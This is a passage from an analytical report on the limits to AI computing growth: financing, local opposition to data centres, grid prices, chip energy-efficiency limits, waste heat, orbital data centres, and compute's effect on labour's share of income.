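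Some of this borrowing is done by companies set up for a single deal, which buy chips and lease them to an AI developer. The debt does not appear in the developer's own accounts. Forkast puts the debt behind Anthropic's chip leases at $71 billion. For about $30 billion of that debt, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees part of their future value. The guarantee reassures lenders, but in an AI slump Broadcom would have to pay out on old chips while selling fewer new ones.

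A halt in lending is a bigger danger to construction than more expensive borrowing, which would not stop it by itself. In the worked example, raising the required return from 10% to 15% increases the revenue needed from $10.0 billion to $11.4 billion a year, a smaller increase than if chips lasted three years instead of five. Investors have already changed their minds once about specialised AI cloud companies, which more than doubled in market value between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of the gain by February 2026. Wachter and Wachter warn that even the five largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with their investment.

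### Local opposition and household bills

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure to restrict their construction. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

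State governments have begun to act too. In July, New York introduced the first statewide moratorium, which gives regulators up to a year to write rules protecting electricity customers, the environment and the grid. By then, legislatures in 15 states had considered temporary bans, and nearly half of those proposals had failed, Latitude Media reported. Even before these measures, opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA.

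A rejected project can move to another town, but the choice of sites is limited. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA. If towns near cities keep rejecting projects, developers will have to use remote sites, where they may need to build new power lines.

Whether data centres raise household electricity prices depends on how much spare capacity the grid has. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and sells 100 TWh a year, so fixed costs add 10 cents to each kilowatt-hour. If data centres buy another 10 TWh and the grid can supply it with existing equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 9.1 cents. If the grid needs new equipment costing $2 billion a year, it rises to 10.9 cents, unless regulators make the data centres pay for the new equipment.

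Electricity prices have risen with demand in some places but not in others. The IEA found that rising demand did not necessarily go with higher retail prices in US states, Europe and Asia between 2019 and 2024. But James reports that the independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states including Virginia, attributed a 75.5% increase in the region's power costs to data centres. The IEA's comparison ends before the fastest growth in AI demand, so it is weak evidence about grids that are now short of capacity. In those places, opponents' complaints about bills are well founded.

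### Can AI outbid other users?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so developers can afford to pay much more for it than most other users can. In the worked example, electricity costs about 7% of the revenue that a gigawatt needs to earn. If the price of electricity tripled, the data centre's costs would rise by 15%. Costs would rise by 67% at a factory that spends a third of its budget on electricity, and it might have to close. Levitt and Giuffre, of S&P Global, therefore argue that limits on the US grid do not mean data centres' demand will go unmet. They expect buyers to pay more for sources that can supply power quickly or independently of the grid.

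The value of building quickly depends on whether the developer already has the chips. Suppose onsite gas costs 14 cents more per kilowatt-hour than the grid, or $1.2 billion more a year for a gigawatt. If $30 billion of chips sat idle for a year without power, the owner would lose about $9 billion of revenue after electricity costs. Avoiding that loss would justify paying the higher price for more than seven years. But if the developer can wait to buy the chips until power is available, a year's delay leaves only the building idle, at a cost of $1.3 billion. Avoiding that cost would justify the higher price for little more than a year, unless the computing would earn well above its cost.

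At present, getting computing capacity running sooner is often worth the extra cost. About half of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter came from short-term contracts that it says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. BloombergNEF attributes the boom in onsite gas power to the "huge financial rewards" of starting up quickly.

Developers cannot overcome every shortage by paying more, however, because grid operators mostly allocate connections by rules. BloombergNEF finds that Singapore favours projects that serve national objectives, Spain ranks them by sustainability, and German operators give more weight to how far along a project is. Price is not a factor in any of these processes, although EDF, the French power company, does consider it in its tender for sites.

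Running 25 GW of new AI servers a year entirely on onsite gas would require 33–43 GW of turbines, about half to 85% of what the leading manufacturers can make. AI companies might be able to pay for them, but utilities would then have fewer turbines to supply everyone else until factories expanded. If household bills rose as a result, more voters would have a reason to block data centres. The argument that AI companies can outbid other buyers is therefore strong for equipment and private power contracts, but weak where regulators or voters decide.

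### Delays and ceilings

A delay postpones growth in data-centre electricity use without lowering the level it eventually reaches. If use grows by 14% a year, as in the IEA's Base Case to 2030, a three-year delay makes it about a third lower in any given year than it would otherwise have been. Waits for transformers, turbines and grid connections mostly have this effect, because additional orders and delays encourage suppliers to expand.

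A fixed limit on yearly production has a stronger effect because equipment wears out. If manufacturers could supply at most 25 GW of AI servers a year, and each server lasted five years, AI capacity would stop growing at 125 GW. Running at half its maximum power, that capacity would use about 550 TWh a year, or 1.9% of the electricity the world consumed in 2025. Memory production sets such a limit today, but new factories will raise that limit.

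Public opposition limits construction in the long term only if it is widespread and lasting. A one-year moratorium delays projects, and a ban in one state moves them elsewhere. Permanent restrictions across most of the United States could limit AI computing's share of the country's electricity use, but its share of the world's electricity use would depend on how many other countries accepted the projects.

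Revenue could limit construction worldwide, because nobody will keep replacing chips that do not pay for themselves. If AI data centres need $10 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt, those using a tenth of the world's electricity would need $3.6 trillion a year, or about 3% of gross world product, even if they ran at full power all the time. Using half would require $32 trillion, or 28%. Both figures assume that all other electricity use stays at its 2025 level. Cheaper or longer-lasting chips would lower the revenue needed, but faster construction would not.

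## Physical limits on computation and heat

However much companies spend on computing, every operation takes some minimum amount of energy, nearly all of which becomes heat. Conventional chips could reach their efficiency limit in the 2040s if they keep improving at recent rates. Heat is a more distant limit, because computing would have to use dozens of times as much energy as people now use for all purposes to warm the planet by one degree.

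### The minimum energy for a computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

minimum heat = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. A bit can be 0 or 1, but after erasure it has a single known value. The computer has become more orderly, so the second law of thermodynamics requires disorder to increase somewhere else, in the form of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

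Practical chips use millions of times more energy per operation than Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why. (CMOS is the standard technology for making chips.) At Landauer's limit, random thermal motion would often flip a bit, so a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much energy. One arithmetic operation also takes many switches. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and around 30 of them switch each time. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that number to 3,000.

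Wires add more. Each time a wire carries a signal, the chip loses roughly

energy = capacitance per metre × length × voltage²,

where capacitance is the charge a wire holds per volt. With typical current values of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, 240 nanometres and 0.7 volts, the loss is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times Landauer's limit. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but capacitance per metre did not fall between 2007 and 2022. Lower voltages would save energy too, until so much current leaked through the transistors that the saving disappeared.

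### How far chips can still improve

Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a plausible range and combined them in a simulation. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation).

The estimate may be too optimistic for inference because it includes only the short wires inside arithmetic units. Reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, more than 30 times as much as a 16-bit operation, and a language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly.

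Rubin, a 2026 chip from NVIDIA, performs up to 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second. It draws 2.3 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. That is 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, so the central limit is about 310 times higher. At 40% a year, the recent rate according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024),

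years remaining = ln(310) ÷ ln(1.4) = 17,

which would put the end of the improvement around 2043. The table also shows a slower rate, and limits one standard deviation below and above the central estimate.

| Limit, operations per joule | Gain remaining after Rubin | Years at 40% a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 × 10¹⁴ | 62-fold | 12 | 16 |
| 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 310-fold | 17 | 22 |
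| 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1,550-fold | 22 | 28 |

Progress could slow well before then. For 16-bit operations, Rubin is only about a quarter more efficient than the H100, though this comparison slightly understates the progress because Rubin's design favours 4-bit work. Much of the recent gain has come from calculating with shorter numbers, and designers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice more. This suggests that one source of the 40% rate is running out.

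The limit also affects the earlier calculations for 2050. Gains of 35% a year from 2026 to 2050 would make chips 1,340 times as efficient, more than four times what the central limit allows. If chip efficiency stopped improving at that limit, a 10% share of the world's electricity in 2050 would support about 520 times as much computing as data centres will do in 2030, instead of 2,260 times.

Electricity use would then have to grow faster to sustain the same growth in computing. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). With efficiency rising 1.4-fold a year, the electrical power those chips need grows about 1.8-fold. Without efficiency gains, it would grow 2.5-fold.

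The price of computing would also have a floor. Electricity costs about 7% of the revenue that a gigawatt of computing needs to earn. Even if chips and buildings became free, with electricity at the same price, a 310-fold efficiency gain could cut the cost of a given computation by at most about 4,400-fold. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye found for AI, prices would drop that far in just over three years. Any further decline would have to come from better algorithms or cheaper power.

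### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it has no minimum energy per operation. It could also recover most of the energy stored in its transistors and wires, which conventional chips turn into heat each time they switch. Ho and colleagues leave such designs out of their estimate because they would require substantially redesigning today's chips.

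Reversible circuits save energy by working slowly. In an idealised circuit, taking twice as long over each operation halves the energy lost, but doing the same work in the same time then takes twice as many chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs $30,000 to buy and about $3,000 to run for five years. If a reversible chip had the same price and used the same power at full speed, running two at half speed would save $1,500 of electricity but add $30,000 in chip costs. The technique would be worthwhile only if chips became very cheap or power very scarce. In that case, computing could keep growing long after conventional chips reached their limit, with much less growth in electricity use.

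### Heat on Earth

Computers do hardly any lasting physical work, so nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. A 1 GW data centre on four square kilometres of land gives off 250 watts of heat per square metre, slightly more than the 240 watts per square metre of sunlight that Earth absorbs on average.

The heat from data centres is negligible at the scale of the whole planet. Data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, which adds about 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reports that all human energy use, about 20,000 GW, adds around 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have emitted.

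But exponential growth would make heat a problem within a century. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, estimates the effect by assuming that Earth warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives:

temperature = [(sunlight absorbed + waste heat) ÷ σ]^(1/4) + 33,

where the temperature is in kelvin, both flows are in watts per square metre, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and 33 kelvin is the warming from the natural greenhouse effect. The table applies this formula to data centres whose electricity use keeps growing by 17% a year, as it did in 2025.

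| Electricity use of data centres | Power | Year reached | Warming from their heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to all human energy use today | 20 TW | 2063 (38 years) | 0.01 °C |
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1,230 TW | 2089 (64 years) | 0.6 °C |
| Enough to boil water at the surface | 264,000 TW | 2123 (98 years) | 85 °C |

The simple formula probably underestimates warming. Balbi and Lingam compared a similar formula with climate simulations of industrialised regions and found 20–50% more warming in the simulations.

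Murphy's own example assumes that all human energy use grows 2.3% a year, which would heat the Earth enough to boil water in just over 400 years. He uses it to show that extrapolating past growth is absurd, and thinks energy use will stop growing long before heat becomes a real concern. The same is true of computing. If AI produced as much value per kilowatt-hour as it did in 2025, using 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would produce nearly 170 times today's gross world product.

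The amount of heat also depends on the power source. Nuclear and fossil-fuel stations typically lose at least half of their energy as heat before any electricity reaches a computer. If they supplied all the power, total heat would reach the 1% level about four years sooner. Solar panels use sunlight that Earth would mostly have absorbed anyway, but they are darker than many surfaces they cover. If a panel reflects 10% of sunlight where the ground reflected 30%, the site absorbs an extra 20% of the sunlight. If the panel also turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity, the added heat equals the electricity produced. More efficient panels or darker ground would reduce the heat added per unit of electricity.

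Heat limits the amount of electricity that computing can use, but hardly affects computing's share of total electricity use. If data centres used half of the world's electricity in 2050, or 47,500 TWh, their heat would warm the planet by about 0.003 °C. Carbon dioxide from any gas or coal plants that supplied them would cause far more warming.

### Computing in orbit

Satellites could avoid several of the obstacles that slow construction on the ground. They don't need a grid connection or local approval for a site. Their heat goes into space instead of warming Earth. SpaceX expects a solar panel in space to produce more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground, because it gets constant sunlight and has no atmosphere above it.

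SpaceX's 2026 share prospectus sets a target of launching 100 GW of AI computing a year by the late 2020s, as summarised in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (Eka, 2026). According to Space Connect, SpaceX calculates that a million tonnes of satellites a year, each tonne providing 100 kW, would add 100 GW.

Cooling is harder in space than on the ground because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. Satellites can lose heat only by radiating it, which makes radiators a serious design problem. A flat radiator at 45 °C, the temperature at which Rubin racks take in coolant, emits at most 1,160 watts per square metre from its two sides combined. Radiating one gigawatt would therefore take at least 0.86 square kilometres of radiators. The solar panels needed to supply that gigawatt would be larger, at about 2.9 square kilometres if they converted 25% of the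 sunlight.

Panels, radiators and computers all add to the weight, and launch capacity is the biggest gap between the plan and current practice. The world launches about 3,000 tonnes a year, which would add 0.3 GW if it were all AI satellites. Launching a million tonnes a year would take 5,000 flights by Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, at 200 tonnes each, or one every 1 hour 45 minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that Starship was still in testing in May 2026 and that SpaceX planned to launch its first AI satellites as early as 2028. The target date is not realistic, because the mass launched worldwide would have to grow about sevenfold every year to reach a million tonnes in 2029.

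The official timetable is much slower. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million of them and for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC approved part of the application in November and deferred the rest (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute*, 2026). SpaceX must have its first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the complete constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The satellites will be 70–75 metres long (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

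SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives a sample layout in which about half the satellites orbit close to the poles and can stay in sunlight almost all the time. The others orbit nearer the equator and would spend up to about a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow, where they would need batteries or have to pause computing.

Computers in orbit would avoid the cost of electricity, which is about $3.7 billion over five years for a gigawatt of computing on the ground. At 100 kW per tonne, a gigawatt of computing in orbit would weigh 10,000 tonnes, so the saving would cover launch costs of at most about $370 per kilogram. Avoiding the cost of a building as well would raise the saving to about $1,000 per kilogram, but that would also have to cover the panels, radiators and satellite bodies. Speed is a stronger reason to go into orbit, if rockets can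 deliver computers sooner than utilities can connect them.

Moving to orbit does not ease the memory shortage, and 100 GW a year is four times what memory makers can support in 2027. Repair is also much harder, since no technician can swap a failed part. SpaceX expects the satellites to need little maintenance, but it would have to replace them as they age. If they lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 500 GW, and each year a million tonnes of old satellites would have to leave orbit. SpaceX plans to deploy the satellites in phases so that it can monitor how launches and re-entries affect the atmosphere.

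A fleet of 500 GW could use up to 4,400 TWh a year, equal to 15% of the world's electricity consumption in 2025. But none of that electricity would come from a national grid, so statistics that cover only electricity use on Earth would leave it out. Computing's share of economic output could then rise while its measured share of electricity use stayed flat or fell.

### Machine compute and human compute

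These limits also affect compute's share of income, because in Restrepo's theorem that share depends on how machine compute compares with human compute. Replacing one person could take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, so human compute for 8 billion people is 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second.

The world's electricity consumption averaged 3.3 TW in 2025. A 100 MW site full of Rubin chips performs up to 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second, or 1.4 × 10¹³ per joule. At that efficiency, all the world's electricity could power 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations per second. This is six times total human compute at the low end of Restrepo's range, but less than 1% at the high end. With chips at the central efficiency limit, the same electricity could power 1,900 times human compute at the low end and about twice as much at the high end.

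The next table converts these amounts into labour's share of income using Restrepo's formula, which divides human compute by the total of human and machine compute. The conversion assumes that AI can do all work, that 4-bit operations are precise enough and that chips always run at full speed. Ho and colleagues note that 4 bits is in line with estimates of the brain's precision.

| Power and chips | Operations per second | Labour's share if a person equals 10¹⁵ | Labour's share if a person equals 10¹⁸ |
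|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity used in 2025, Rubin chips | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 15% | 99% |
| 10% of electricity in 2050, chips at the limit | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.3% | 74% |
| All electricity used in 2025, chips at the limit | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 0.05% | 34% |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight, chips at the limit | 5.8 × 10³⁰ | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The thousandfold uncertainty about how much computation the brain does matters more than anything else in the table. With Rubin chips, the equivalent of one person needs 71 watts at the low end and 71 kW at the high end. At the earlier figure of $10 billion a year per gigawatt, that costs between about $700 and $700,000 a year. Few employers would replace anyone at the higher cost. Neither end is a firm bound, because an AI system may need much more or much less computation than a brain to do the same job.

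No power supply on Earth could run enough conventional chips to reach Restrepo's long-run figure of 10⁵⁴ operations per second. At the central efficiency limit, those chips would need 2 × 10³⁸ watts, about 550 billion times the Sun's output, while the Milky Way has only about 100 billion stars, according to Murphy. Even if each operation erased only one bit, at exactly Landauer's limit and at room temperature, the computation would need the output of more than 7 million Suns. Reaching the figure would therefore require both a different kind of computer and expansion far beyond the solar system.

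Restrepo's conclusion about income does not depend on such a large number. Labour's share falls to 1% once there is 99 times as much machine compute as human compute. With chips at the limit, that would take about 170 GW at the low end of the range, less than the capacity the IEA expects all data centres to have in 2030. At the high end it would take 170 TW, more than eight times today's total human energy use. The heat from 170 TW would warm the planet by only about 0.1 °C, but supplying that much power would require 50 times the electricity the world uses now.

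Restrepo's assumption that compute grows without limit cannot hold forever on Earth. If compute stopped growing, labour's share would settle at a fixed level instead of falling to zero. Economic growth would also fade, because in the model it depends on growth in compute. Electric power would then be the scarce resource, and its owners could receive much of the income, as landowners did in the cabin example.
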